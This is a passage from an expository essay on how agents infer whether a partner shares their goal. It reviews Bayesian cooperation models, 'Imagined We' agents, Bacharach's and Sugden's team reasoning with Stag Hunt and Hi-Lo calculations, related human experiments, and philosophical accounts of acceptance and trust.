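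About 50 pairs of people played each of four such games for 30 rounds. In every game some pairs settled into cooperation, though more often in the two coordination games than in the two social dilemmas. The model predicted each round from the rounds before it, and its predictions of how often each pair would cooperate correlated with the actual rates at 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested versions with only one mode, which always cooperated or always competed. These versions' predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.60 to 0.91 in the coordination games but never above 0.45 in the dilemmas. An agent that assumes cooperation can therefore predict people fairly well when their interests coincide, but poorly when they can gain by defecting.

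Two cooperating players can still get in each other's way if they have different values of *w*. Suppose one has to walk around the other, and whoever does so earns 7 points while the other earns 9. The group's total is 16 either way, but if each player thinks the group should favour her, both will wait. The agents in the model therefore infer *w* from earlier rounds as well, and a player who patiently insists on the better share tends to get it.

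Shum and colleagues extended the approach to three hunters, so the algorithm has to infer who is working with whom. Each scene contains two hares and two stags. A hare is worth 1 point to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 20, but at least two hunters must enter its square at the same moment, and they split the points. The algorithm considers every way to divide the hunters into teams. It assumes that members of a team plan jointly and that everyone else responds to what they expect the others to do. The algorithm starts with a uniform prior over these arrangements and updates it after every move.

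Thirty-seven people watched the same nine scenes and rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. Their ratings were close to the algorithm's, and a single move was often enough to show that two hunters were a team. In one scene, hunters B and C seem to be cornering a stag until C goes for a hare at the last minute, and both the people's and the algorithm's ratings for that pair then fell. People were generally slower and less confident than the algorithm, but in another scene they decided sooner that two hunters were a team. Shum and colleagues could reproduce this by giving cooperation a higher prior. People may therefore start out leaning towards the alignment assumption, but they gave it up when a hunter turned aside.

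Both models infer whether agents are cooperating. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make all the players' desires common knowledge, so their agent has to infer only whether its partner is cooperating, not what it wants. Shum and colleagues' algorithm observes the hunt from outside, so it loses nothing by waiting for another move, and the hunters don't react to its conclusions.

### The Imagined We

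In a related family of models, called the *Imagined We*, each agent imagines a single mind that directs the whole group, though no such mind exists. The agent asks what "we" believe, want and intend, and then does its own part. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, point out that agents may imagine slightly different versions of this mind and will coordinate smoothly only if the versions match.

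Agents can bring their hypotheses about a shared goal into line by watching each other. Tang, Stacy and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, simulated hunters who have to commit to one target among several tempting ones. Suppose there are two equally good stags and no plan, and one hunter happens to drift towards the stag on the left. Both hunters take this as slight evidence that "we" are after the left stag, so both become slightly more likely to move that way, and those movements give them further evidence. Tang and colleagues found that the hunters could start at random and create a joint intention this way, by inferring one that did not yet exist.

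*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* compares these Imagined We hunters with people and with agents trained to share their rewards. People and the Imagined We hunters could keep their team's performance high, but the reward-sharing agents could not. If this is right, hunters who want the same payoff still have to settle on the same target and stick to it in order to cooperate in such a hunt.

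Stacy and colleagues added communication. A signaller and a receiver stand in a grid with up to nine coloured shapes, and only the signaller knows which one is the target. Both get 8 points if either reaches it, and both pay 1 point for every step that either takes. The signaller can walk to the target, give up, or name one feature, such as "red" or "circle", which may fit several of the shapes. The receiver then infers the goal:

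P(our goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | our goal) × P(our goal)

It also considers which shapes it makes sense for the receiver to fetch instead of the signaller. In trials with nine shapes where asking for help was the best option, the pair earned 71.5 per cent of the highest possible score. Agents that reasoned only about what the word was likely to mean earned 3.7 per cent, and those that reasoned only about who should fetch what earned 19.4 per cent.

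Every hypothesis in this formula is about *our* goal. The receiver can be unsure whether we want the red circle or the red square, but it has no hypothesis on which the signaller wants something for itself. It also assumes that the signal is true. Likewise, the hunters are uncertain about which target "we" intend to catch, but never about whether there is a "we". The Imagined We models therefore assume that there is a shared goal and infer only *which* one it is. The model in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar assumption when it infers a team's shared goal from its members' actions and the instructions that one gives the other.

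These models rely heavily on Bayesian inference, but they give the alignment assumption a prior of 1. If a partner walks towards a private target, an Imagined We hunter that has this target on its list will infer that "we" are going there and follow.

### Partners with models of their own

Pitliya and colleagues' agent doesn't assume that its partner has the same model of the world. It keeps four sets of beliefs: about its own situation, the rest of the world, its partner's situation, and what its partner believes about the world. It can therefore know something its partner doesn't, and predict what the partner will do without that knowledge. To choose a move, it works out what the partner will probably do, considers its own possible replies, and then imagines what it and its partner would each observe.

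This was enough to avoid a collision in the central square when two agents swapped corners on a three-by-three grid. Pitliya and colleagues had not given either agent a preference for avoiding collisions. The agents without theory of mind could see each other, but they treated every move their partner could make as equally likely.

In the second task, apples can grow in the top and bottom rows of the grid but not in the middle one. Both agents know there is an apple in the bottom right corner, and both start equally far from it. They don't know whether there are others, and only one agent can eat each apple. Without theory of mind, both went for the apple they knew about, and one wasted the trip. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted its partner would take that apple, so it explored elsewhere and found another, and both agents ate.

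Each agent cared only about its own reward. The better result came from accurately predicting what its partner would do, without assuming that they shared goals. Prediction was enough because two agents can look for apples separately. A stag hunter needs its partner's help, so it won't get a stag even if it correctly predicts that its partner will go after a hare.

Pitliya and colleagues do not treat the partner's goals as a hypothesis either. They told their agents what the partners wanted and gave them fixed models of the partners, leaving it to future work to have agents learn both. They also report only example runs of each task, without statistics over repeated runs. Their results show that an agent can represent a partner's goals separately from its own and benefit from doing so, but not that it can learn what those goals are.

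### The cost of inference and the problem of starting

Full inference about a partner can take a lot of computation. The observer has to consider every combination of goals and beliefs that the partner might have, and if the partner is also making inferences, its beliefs include beliefs about the observer. Pitliya and colleagues' calculations grow exponentially with the number of agents, and Shum and colleagues say that theirs scale poorly too, so modellers usually limit how deep the reasoning goes. This may not reduce performance much. Stacy and colleagues found that even their shallowest version outperformed the alternatives, although its agents could rely on a goal that was shared by design.

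In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) measured how much longer a model takes when it does not assume that a person knows everything the observer knows. They recorded 687 routes that people took through six small mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and some participants could not see which exit was which or where the walls were. A model that considered every possible arrangement of walls would have had to handle about 10⁷⁸. Pöppel and Kopp's "full" model considered only two possibilities, that the person knew the layout or did not, and combined them with four goals and 24 arrangements of the exits. It still took about 28 times as long as the simplest model, which assumed that the person knew everything the observer knew.

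The full model was not much better at predicting people's next moves than the simple ones, because it allowed for so many combinations of goals and beliefs that almost any move seemed about equally likely. The most accurate model overall was a fifth one, which took only about twice as long as the simplest. It starts with the simplest assumptions and adds up the surprise of each move, measured as −ln P(move). When the total passes a threshold, it checks whether another model would explain the person's behaviour better. It then raises the threshold by half so that it does not keep checking.

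An agent could handle the alignment assumption in the same way. It would assume a shared goal, as if its prior were 1, until its partner had surprised it enough to reopen the question. In the example of the well, a step away adds 1.61 to the total surprise and a step towards it adds 0.22, so with a threshold of 5, four steps away would trigger a check. Because the total never goes down, a partner that really was heading for the well would also trigger a check after about ten steps on average, but this false alarm would take only a little computation. Pöppel and Kopp did not test anything like this with partners, however. The people in their mazes were on their own and had no reason to think about who was watching.

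Two cautious agents may never start to cooperate, even if inference takes less computation. In Aumann's version of the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter will do the same with a probability above 7/8. Suppose each hunter thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the other is after the stag. This is too low, so both hunt hare. Each then sees the other hunting hare and, with the same likelihoods as in the example of the well, lowers the probability to 0.4, and after the next round to 0.16. Both would gladly have hunted stag with a partner they could count on, but each mistook the other's doubt for a private goal.

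This happens partly because the likelihoods make B's choice depend only on what B wants. A more careful model would allow for B's doubts about A. A would then no longer conclude that B doesn't want the stag, but it would still expect B to hunt hare, and so would still hunt hare itself.

One of the hunters has to try hunting stag first. If they will meet many times, A can do so once as an experiment. A loses 7 points if B hunts hare, but each later joint stag hunt brings 2 points more than hunting hare would have, so A comes out ahead if the experiment leads to at least four of them. In a single meeting, A can't recover the loss. A higher prior on a shared goal would also get the hunters started, and people may have one, if Shum and colleagues are right about their participants. The Imagined We hunters need only one random step to start, because their model doesn't include the possibility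 that there is no "we".

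## Reasoning as members of a team

Two hunters who would both rather have the stag can end up hunting hare because each is waiting for the other to look reliable. Defenders of *team reasoning* think each hunter should ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my partner will probably do?" She could then conclude that the two of them should hunt the stag, and do her own part.

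The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the most detailed versions of this idea. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) write out both versions step by step, from premises to a conclusion about what to do, which makes it easier to see what each assumes about the partner.

### Why best replies do not lead to High

In Hi-Lo, each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose A thinks B will choose High with probability *p*. High is then worth 2*p* to A and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so A should choose High if *p* is above 1/3. B follows the same rule, so to estimate *p*, A has to know whether B thinks A will choose High with probability above 1/3. That depends on what B thinks A thinks, and so on without end. No step in this reasoning gives either player a reason to expect High, and if both expected Low, both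 would choose it and their expectations would be just as correct.

A could try to cut this short by treating B's choice as the toss of a coin. High would then be worth 1 and Low only 1/2. Gold and Colman explain why perfectly rational players cannot reason this way. If the argument were sound, B could follow it too and would choose High for certain, which contradicts the premise that B is equally likely to choose either. (People who are less than perfectly rational may still get to High like this, and experimenters have tested whether they do.)

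Caring about each other doesn't help the players. Both get the same payoff in every cell of Hi-Lo, so A's payoffs stay the same however much weight A gives to B's share. Gold and Sugden make a similar point with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 8 each, mutual defection pays 6 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the lone cooperator gets nothing. If both players want only to maximise their average payoff, each values mutual cooperation at 8, mutual defection at 6, and one player cooperating alone at 5. Defecting is no longer always better, but the game is now a variant of Hi-Lo, in which each player has a reason to cooperate only if the other will.

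The alignment assumption is therefore not enough in these games. Even if A and B are each certain that the other is pursuing their shared goal, neither has a reason to choose High.

### From the group's best plan to one's own part

Gold and Sugden set out the basic form of team reasoning for a member of a group *S* whose payoff is *U*:

1. I am a member of *S*.
2. It is common knowledge in *S* that every member identifies with *S*.
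3. It is common knowledge in *S* that every member wants *U* to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in *S* that one combination of actions gives a higher *U* than any other.

The conclusion is that I should do my part in that combination. To *identify* with a group is to think of it as a single agent with one objective. In Hi-Lo, the natural choice for *U* is the payoff both players receive, which is highest when both choose High. Each player therefore concludes that she should choose High.

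This conclusion is unconditional. Best-reply reasoning yields only "if B will choose High, I should too", and to go further it needs a premise about B's choice that nobody can supply. A team reasoner first picks the best combination of actions and then identifies her own part in it. She can then infer that B, who has the same premises, will also choose High. Her expectation about B follows from her decision about what the pair should do, whereas the weak agent in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation resets its expectations first and then acts on them.

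Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, compare the two kinds of reasoning using two colleagues, Olivier and Eric, who can each work hard or do the minimum. If both work hard, each gets 3, and if both do the minimum, each gets 1. If only one works hard, he gets nothing and the other gets 4. Olivier can reason that he should do the minimum because he is better off doing so whatever Eric does. Or he can reason that he and Eric are a team, and that he should work hard because the team does best when both do. Both arguments are instrumental because they go from an objective to the action that serves it. Gold and Sugden think they conflict only because one takes "I" as the agent and the other takes "we", and nobody can reason as both at once.

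Team reasoning cannot settle what to do when several combinations of choices are equally good, as when two friends would be equally happy to meet at the station or the library. The searchers in the fog may have the same problem, because if A reaches the hut and B reaches the bridge, both have what they want, and the pair is no worse off than if both had reached the well. Team reasoning gives them a reason to drop their private goals only if they gain something extra by ending up in the same place, such as when the well has a bucket that takes two people to lift.

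### Bacharach's probability of team reasoning

Common knowledge that both identify with the pair is a lot to require of two strangers. Bacharach dropped this requirement in work published in 1999 and 2006. He thought that whether someone reasons as a member of a team depends on how she *frames* the situation, meaning which concepts she uses to think about it. He compared this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who notices that both would gain by cooperating may see a problem for "us", while a player who notices that her partner could double-cross her may see a problem for "me". Bacharach didn't think people choose their frames, but one person can prompt another's, for example by asking "Would you like to dance?"

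Let ω be the probability that any given player thinks in terms of "we" and so reasons as a team member. A team reasoner doesn't know whether her partner is one too, so she compares *protocols*. A protocol gives each player an instruction, which only team reasoners will follow. She chooses the protocol with the highest expected payoff for the group, allowing for the chance that either player will ignore it.

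In Aumann's Stag Hunt, hunting stag together pays 9 each and hunting hare together pays 7, while a mismatch pays the stag hunter nothing and the hare hunter 8. Suppose that players who don't team reason hunt hare, and that the group's payoff is the average of the two hunters' payoffs. If the protocol tells team reasoners to hunt stag, there are three possibilities:

- Both hunters are team reasoners, with probability ω², and the average is 9.
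- Exactly one is, with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and the average is 4.
- Neither is, with probability (1 − ω)², and the average is 7.

The expected payoff is therefore

9ω² + 4 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 7(1 − ω)² = 8ω² − 6ω + 7

A protocol that tells everyone to hunt hare gives 7 for certain. Hunting stag is better when 8ω² is greater than 6ω, which means when ω is above 3/4. (Telling only one of the two to hunt stag gives 7 − 3ω, which is never better than 7.)

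A hunter who reasons as an individual needs more confidence. If her partner hunts stag with probability *p*, she expects a payoff of 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from hunting hare. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only when *p* is above 7/8.

When ω is between 3/4 and 7/8, a team reasoner hunts stag even though hunting hare would give her a higher expected payoff. Suppose ω is 0.8 and all team reasoners hunt stag. She can expect 7.2 from hunting stag and 7.8 from hunting hare, so she gives up 0.6 on average by hunting stag. But her choice raises her partner's expected payoff from 1.4 to 8.8. The thresholds therefore differ because she has changed what she counts as a good result, not because her partner is more reliable. Two hunters who each gave the other a 0.7 chance of hunting stag would hunt hare even as team reasoners, because 0.7 is below both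 thresholds.

The gap also depends on how the group values its outcomes. If the group valued each outcome by the worse-off hunter's payoff, the three outcomes would be worth 9, 0 and 7, and the team reasoner's threshold would rise to 7/8, the same as the individual's. Gold (2014) points out in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that team reasoning does not require the group to average its members' payoffs. Bacharach expected groups to care about fairness and to prefer any outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody, but he left the details to experiment.

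Gold gives a general formula for the threshold. Rescale the group's payoffs so that joint cooperation is worth 1 and joint defection 0, and let *u* be the value of a mismatch. If *u* is negative, team reasoners should cooperate when ω is at least

2*u* / (2*u* − 1)

In the Stag Hunt, a mismatch gives an average payoff of 4, which is 3 less than joint hare hunting gives. Joint stag hunting gives 2 more than joint hare hunting, so *u* is −1.5 and the threshold is 3/4. If a mismatch gave 6 less than joint hare hunting instead of 3 less, the threshold would be 6/7.

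If *u* is zero or more, there is no threshold. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Albarracin and colleagues' agents played, the pair gets a total of 5 if one player cooperates and the other defects, and 2 if both defect. As Gold and Colman note, a team reasoner who judges outcomes by the total will then cooperate even if she is certain that her partner will defect. She doesn't need the alignment assumption, because her sacrifice benefits the group whether or not her partner thinks of himself as part of it.

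### Sugden's condition of assurance

Sugden objects to this result. He sees team reasoning as a way for people to cooperate to their mutual advantage, so nobody should lose by it or risk being "suckered", as Gold puts it. In *The logic of team reasoning* (Sugden, 2003), people therefore act as team members only if they have assurance that the others endorse the same principle.

Sugden builds this on David Lewis's work on common knowledge. A person has *reason to believe* something if it follows from propositions she accepts by rules of inference she accepts, even if she hasn't drawn the conclusion. A group has *common reason to believe* it if every member has reason to believe it, every member has reason to believe that every member has reason to believe it, and so on. Sugden also needs a variant, which he and Gold call *reciprocal* reason to believe, that leaves out what each person believes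 about herself. A hunter deciding whether to hunt stag can't use "I will hunt stag" as a premise, but she can use "my partner will hunt stag" and "my partner has reason to believe that I will".

With these definitions, the steps of *mutually assured team reasoning* are as follows:

1. I belong to the group *S*.
2. I identify with *S*, and I acknowledge that its objective is *U*.
3. The members of *S* have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them does the same.
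4. They have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them also endorses mutually assured team reasoning and acts on it.
5. They have common reason to believe that one combination of actions is best for *U*.

The conclusion is again that I should do my part in that combination. In the second step, "acknowledge" is weaker than "want". A member who acknowledges the group's objective is ready to pursue it along with the others, but she need not care about it enough to pursue it alone.

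The fourth step looks circular because it refers to the reasoning it is part of. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early commits itself, but the commitment has no effect until enough others do the same. Similarly, someone can endorse this kind of reasoning today but not act on it until she has reason to think that her partner endorses it too.

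That reason has to come from somewhere else, such as experience. If people in a town generally give directions to strangers who ask, each can take this as evidence that the others are willing to do their part in helping one another. Two hunters who have gone after the stag together every autumn have similar evidence. Public commitments can also give assurance, but a mere promise may not. Gold and Colman describe an argument by Aumann about his own version of the Stag Hunt. Each hunter gains if the other hunts stag, whatever she does herself, since she gets 9 instead of 0 if she hunts stag and 8 instead of 7 if she hunts hare. She would therefore promise to hunt stag whether or not she meant to do it, so her partner learns nothing from the promise.

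Assurance that everyone else will do their part doesn't oblige anyone to team reason. Gold stresses that a person can have this assurance and still decide that she doesn't want to reason this way.

Bacharach and Sugden give different advice to a hunter who puts ω at 0.8. Bacharach's team reasoner hunts stag. Gold and Colman suggest that Sugden's demand for assurance requires ω to be 1. If so, his hunter doesn't team reason. She reasons individually instead and hunts hare, because 0.8 is also too low to justify hunting stag on individual reasoning. She is better protected against a partner with a private goal, but two hunters like her will miss the stag whenever either has a little doubt.

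### Does team reasoning still rest on a belief about the partner?

The philosopher Abraham Roth argued in 2014 that someone who reasons as a member of a team still needs a belief, or at least a presumption, about what the other members will do. If he is right, team reasoning cannot replace the alignment assumption, because it depends on something very similar.

Sugden can agree, since his third and fourth steps state the presumption. Defenders of the basic version can reply that the presumption is a belief about how the partner *reasons*, from which the partner's choice follows. In Hi-Lo, a player who knows that her partner is a team reasoner avoids the regress that comes from trying to predict the partner's choice directly. But she still has to know how her partner reasons, and the basic version simply assumes that this is common knowledge.

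Bacharach needs less, because his team reasoner can act with ω below 1. In the Stag Hunt she must still believe that ω is above 3/4, and she can't learn its value from team reasoning itself. Bacharach suggested that when a person comes to see a situation as a problem for "us", she also gets some sense of how likely other people are to see it that way. Like Dawes's argument from one's own preference, this sense misleads people in a minority. If few people think in terms of "we", the few who do are the ones who will hunt the stag, and they will tend to overestimate how many others think as they do.

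Roth's objection therefore holds for games like the Stag Hunt, where doing one's part alone makes things worse for the group. In such games, a team reasoner needs grounds for thinking her partner reasons the same way, or must act on something else, such as trust. The objection fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone cooperator still improves the total payoff. But the team reasoner there acts without assuming anything about her partner, so her reasoning doesn't support making such an assumption.

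### Why should anyone team reason?

Katharine Browne asked in 2018 why anyone should reason this way. Once a person identifies with a group, she can use the steps to work out what to do, but they don't give her a reason to identify with it.

Bacharach and Sugden both deny that instrumental reasoning could give a person a reason to reason as a member of a team. For Bacharach, identifying with a group is a psychological process, and a person weighing her options is already using one frame or another. For Sugden, it is a choice, but it cannot be judged as a means to an end, because every end belongs to some agent and the choice is about which agent to be.

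The philosopher Susan Hurley made the more ambitious argument that an individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone, and that this gives her a reason to act as part of the group. Gold and Colman reply that Hurley is judging the group by the individual's goals, and ask why those goals should have priority. The fact that individuals make the choices is not enough to justify that priority. Strictly speaking, a person makes each choice at a particular moment, and few people think that what she wants at that moment should outrank what is good for her over her whole life.

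Hurley's argument has another difficulty even if the individual's goals do come first. Suppose each hunter must choose whether to become a team reasoner, who will hunt stag, or remain an individual reasoner, who will hunt hare. If both become team reasoners, they get 9 each. If only one does, she gets nothing. Their choice of how to reason is then another Stag Hunt with the same payoffs, and each should become a team reasoner only if the other is more than 7/8 likely to do so.

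Gold and Colman conclude that an answer is most likely to come from morality, for example from an account of what makes a life worthwhile. An agent that doesn't already think of itself and its partner as "we" can therefore reject team reasoning without making any mistake in pursuing its own goals.

### Experiments with human players

Economists and psychologists have tried to find out whether people do reason as members of a team, with or without good reason. Hi-Lo is of little use for this. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) reports that more than 96 per cent of players coordinate on High, but at least two rival theories predict this result.

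*Cognitive hierarchy theory* assumes that people reason to different depths. In its most common form, the shallowest players choose at random, the next level choose the best reply to random choice, and each higher level choose the best reply to the levels below. In Hi-Lo this leads to High because, as in the coin-toss argument, High is the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning* assumes that people choose as though their partner could foresee their choice and would make the best reply to it. In Hi-Lo the partner would reply to High with High and to Low with Low, so High is better.

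Bardsley and colleagues (2010) used less obvious games. In one, two players each chose an item from a set of three 10s and a 9, and won that amount if they chose the same item. Most often they chose the 9. This makes sense for a team, because two players who each pick one of the 10s at random match only a third of the time and win 3.33 on average, while two who pick the 9 always win 9. In another game, players tried to choose the same car brand from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar, and most often chose Ford, the only ordinary brand. When the researchers asked people to guess which items would stand out to others, the favourites were different from those in the coordination games. So players were not simply choosing whatever they thought other people would notice.

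They may still have been replying to a partner who chooses at random. Bardsley and Ule (2017) point out in *Focal Points Revisited* that a player who sees her options as "any 10" and "the 9" would also choose the 9 in reply to such a partner. They therefore ran an experiment with a game in which team reasoning and replying to a random partner lead to different choices. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and if they differ, both lose the larger of the two. The pair does best if both choose 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, 10 loses 8 units on average, while the best choices, 2 and 3, each lose 5.2.

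Forty-four students in Amsterdam played this game both with another person and with a computer that picked its number at random. With a human partner, 64 per cent chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. With the computer, most of the students changed their number, and the most common choice was 1. So they did not assume that a human partner would choose at random.

Players may have chosen 10 simply because it was an attractive number. In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule changed the payoffs so that the best number for the pair was 7, 8 or 5, and players had to do some arithmetic to find it. Of 90 students, 44 chose the best number with a human partner, and 44 chose it when they knew a computer would replace their partner's choice with the best number for the pair. Matching the computer required no trust in a partner, so many of those who missed the best number with a human partner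 may simply have failed to work it out. Some students may also have doubted their human partners, since 26 of the 35 who changed their number between the two conditions chose a lower, and so less risky, number when the partner was human.

These results count strongly against replies to random choice, but not against Stackelberg reasoning, which also leads to the best matching number. The theories compare as follows, if team reasoners are confident enough in their partners:

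| | Hi-Lo | Stag Hunt | Matching numbers from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best reply to random choice** | High | Hare | 2 or 3 |
| **Stackelberg reasoning** | High | Stag | 10 |
| **Team reasoning** | High | Stag | 10 |

Players in the matching game also always win or lose together, so neither has a private goal. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would reason as a team with a partner who might be tempted by a private goal.

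Researchers need asymmetric games, in which the two players' positions differ, to distinguish team reasoning from Stackelberg reasoning. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence ran two such experiments, also published in 2014, using games with three or four options for each player and no outcome that was obviously best for both. They reported that players used Stackelberg reasoning more often in the simpler games and team reasoning more often in the complicated ones, and that many seemed simply to choose the best reply to a partner who picks at random.

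There is a hint of the same mixture in Pulford and colleagues' symmetric games, which 72 people played in the first of two experiments. In four of the games, the Stackelberg solution paid each player 3 and gave the pair its highest total, and between 78 and 89 per cent of players chose it. In two others it paid each player 1, and 21 and 39 per cent chose it. A third would have done so by chance. Pulford and colleagues suggest that players may have been considering what was good for the pair, although these games can't establish that.

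*Team Reasoning as a Guide to Coordination* (Lahno and Lahno, 2014) reports the most direct evidence against team reasoning. Participants first played a series of Hi-Lo games, in which matching on red paid each player 5 and matching on blue paid each 4, so that pairs could get used to choosing red. The researchers then changed the game so that a chance device might force a player to choose blue. In one version, this could happen to only one player. In another, it could happen to either player independently, and neither knew whether the other was free to choose.

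Suppose each player is free with probability 0.85 in the version where both are at risk. If free players choose red, the pair can expect

5 × 0.85² + 4 × 0.15² ≈ 3.7

each. If everyone chooses blue, they get 4 for certain, so a team should switch to blue. But a player who learns that she is free will see things differently. If her partner chooses red when free, red now seems to offer 5 × 0.85, or 4.25. She has left out the cases in which the device forces her to choose blue while her partner chooses red, and both get nothing. A team's plan has to take those cases into account, so a team reasoner must ignore the fact that she is free.

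Lahno and Lahno found that people did not behave this way. They tended to stick to the choice they were used to, even when the best plan for the team had changed, and their decisions depended partly on information that only they had. Lahno and Lahno think cognitive hierarchy theory may explain this behaviour better.

Their finding is relevant to the 3/4 threshold in the Stag Hunt. A hunter who reasons as a team member knows that she is doing so. If she took this into account, the expected average from the stag protocol would be 9ω + 4(1 − ω), which is above 7 when ω is above 3/5. Bacharach's threshold is higher because it also counts the cases in which she would not have been a team reasoner and would have let down a partner who was. If people use private information as Lahno and Lahno's participants did, those who think in terms of "we" may hunt stag even when they are less confident in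 their partners than Bacharach's calculation requires.

The participants' tendency to stick to habit fits more easily with Sugden's later work. According to Gold and Colman, he came to accept that a team can keep to a convention that benefits everyone even when a better one is available. But this version of team reasoning also allows two players of Hi-Lo to settle on Low.

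## Acting on the assumption without believing it

Bacharach's team reasoner must consider it fairly likely that her partner reasons as she does, and Sugden's must have assurance. An agent that has just met its partner may meet neither condition but still has to decide what to do next. On the fourth view, the agent can, for practical reasons, take the shared goal as given when deciding, while believing only as much as its evidence supports.

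The argument for acting on the assumption without believing it is that some considerations can support a decision but not a belief. A's belief about what B will do should rest only on evidence about B, but A's decision also depends on how soon it has to act, how much thinking it can do first, and how B will interpret its hesitation. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs would probably drop it if each kept checking whether the other really wanted it at the bottom. Some evidence about a partner also appears only once the two have started working together, so an agent that waits for that evidence before starting may never get it.

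### Accepting a proposition in a context

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that people decide partly on the basis of what they *accept*, or take for granted, which can differ from what they believe. In one of his examples, a man owns a chair and a tall ladder. He thinks they are equally likely to be in good condition and would bet on both at the same odds. He takes the chair's good condition for granted when he sits down, but not the ladder's when he is about to climb it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse.

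People can also accept something they think is probably false. Someone who can't afford to run out of money halfway through building a house may plan as if the costs will reach the top of the estimate, even though she thinks they will probably be lower. She will spend her money according to the plan, so she isn't just supposing it for the sake of argument, and she isn't pretending, because she isn't trying to fool anyone.

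She can choose to plan this way even though she can't choose what to believe about the costs. *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* summarises the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument that we can't believe things at will, and calls it persuasive. To believe something is to believe that it is true. If she could believe something at will, she could do so whether or not it was true, and she would know this. She could then hardly regard the result as a belief about the world.

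Not everyone agrees that acceptance can guide decisions without belief. Muñoz (2017) describes a familiar but only "alleged" requirement that a person must believe a proposition to take it for granted in reasoning about what to do. The builder seems to be a counterexample, unless she is really reasoning from a belief that costs *might* reach the top of the estimate. A defender of the requirement could reinterpret most cases of acceptance as beliefs about risks.

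When the goals of a partner are unknown, the stakes can be put into a simple rule. Let *p* be A's probability that B is pursuing the shared goal. Let *G* be what A gains by relying on this if it is true, and *L* what A loses if it is false, compared with not relying on it. Relying on it pays on average when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

For a hunter in Aumann's Stag Hunt, *G* is 1 and *L* is 7, which gives the threshold of 7/8 again. Suppose instead that she is deciding where to look for tracks, and following her partner's lead will save her an hour if he is after the stag and waste an hour if he isn't. The threshold is then 1/2. A hunter who puts *p* at 0.7 can reasonably act as if her partner shares her goal when she looks for tracks, but not when she chooses what to hunt.

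The agent could reach both decisions by calculating with 0.7, but one reason to accept the assumption is that it saves work. If B might switch between the well and the bridge at each of ten steps, a complete plan has to cover 1,024 sequences of choices, while a plan that assumes he always chooses the well has to cover only one. The saving is worthwhile only if the simpler plan usually leads to the same action as the complete one. The agent may also rely on B out of loyalty to a friend or a wish to build a working relationship. She could count these reasons as part of *G* when calculating, but they are not evidence that he will cooperate.

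### Trust that goes beyond the evidence

Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of reliance under the name of trust. Richard Holton argued in 1994 that people can decide to trust someone to do something without believing that the person will do it. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* quotes his example of a shopkeeper who discovers that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft. It seems that she can decide whether to trust him with the till. In Holton's other example, a student in a drama class stands in the middle of a circle, closes her eyes and lets herself fall backwards, and the others are supposed to catch her. Just before she falls, she may be very unsure that they will, and decide to trust them anyway.

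On Holton's account, the person falling relies on the others, meaning that she plans on the supposition that they will catch her. She also regards them as responsible people whom she could feel grateful to or resent. A confidence trickester relies on his victim too, but he is merely disappointed if the victim lets him down, while someone who trusted would feel betrayed. Holton's leap is therefore a decision to rely on a person in this way, which is close to acceptance with a personal attitude added.

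An agent can accept an assumption without that attitude, which matters if the searchers in the fog are machines or animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, most philosophers would agree that talk of trusting institutions or artificial intelligence makes sense only if such trust shares important features with trust between persons. Acceptance doesn't have to resemble trust between persons, because A can take B's goal as given without being able to resent B.

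H. J. N. Horsburgh (1960) used the term *therapeutic trust* for relying on someone partly to make him more trustworthy. The shopkeeper might risk leaving her employee alone with the till because she thinks the responsibility will do him good. McGeer (2008), in *Trust, hope and empowerment*, gives hope a larger role. Hoping for more from someone than the evidence would lead one to expect lets him see himself as able to live up to that hope, which may encourage him to do so.

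In *The Leap of Faith*, Möllering (2006) says that people who trust have some grounds for it and treat the remaining uncertainty as if it had turned out well. He calls this leap past the uncertainty *suspension*, and thinks that accounts of trust usually leave it out. He takes the idea from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote about a century earlier that a farmer's belief that his crops will grow is only weak inductive knowledge, but that trust in a person contains a further element. Simmel found this element hard to describe and compared it to religious faith.

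Möllering illustrates this with a 1996 study by Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer of temporary teams such as film crews. The specialists on these teams have little or no history together but have to depend on one another at once, and they often act as if they already trusted each other. Möllering considers three explanations. First, the project's success affects everyone's reputation, so they have reason to cooperate. Second, they know what a camera operator or an editor normally does. Third, they can begin with small commitments and increase them as the work goes well. None of this guarantees that a particular colleague is competent or committed, and many such teams fail, so Möllering concludes that their members must also suspend their doubts.

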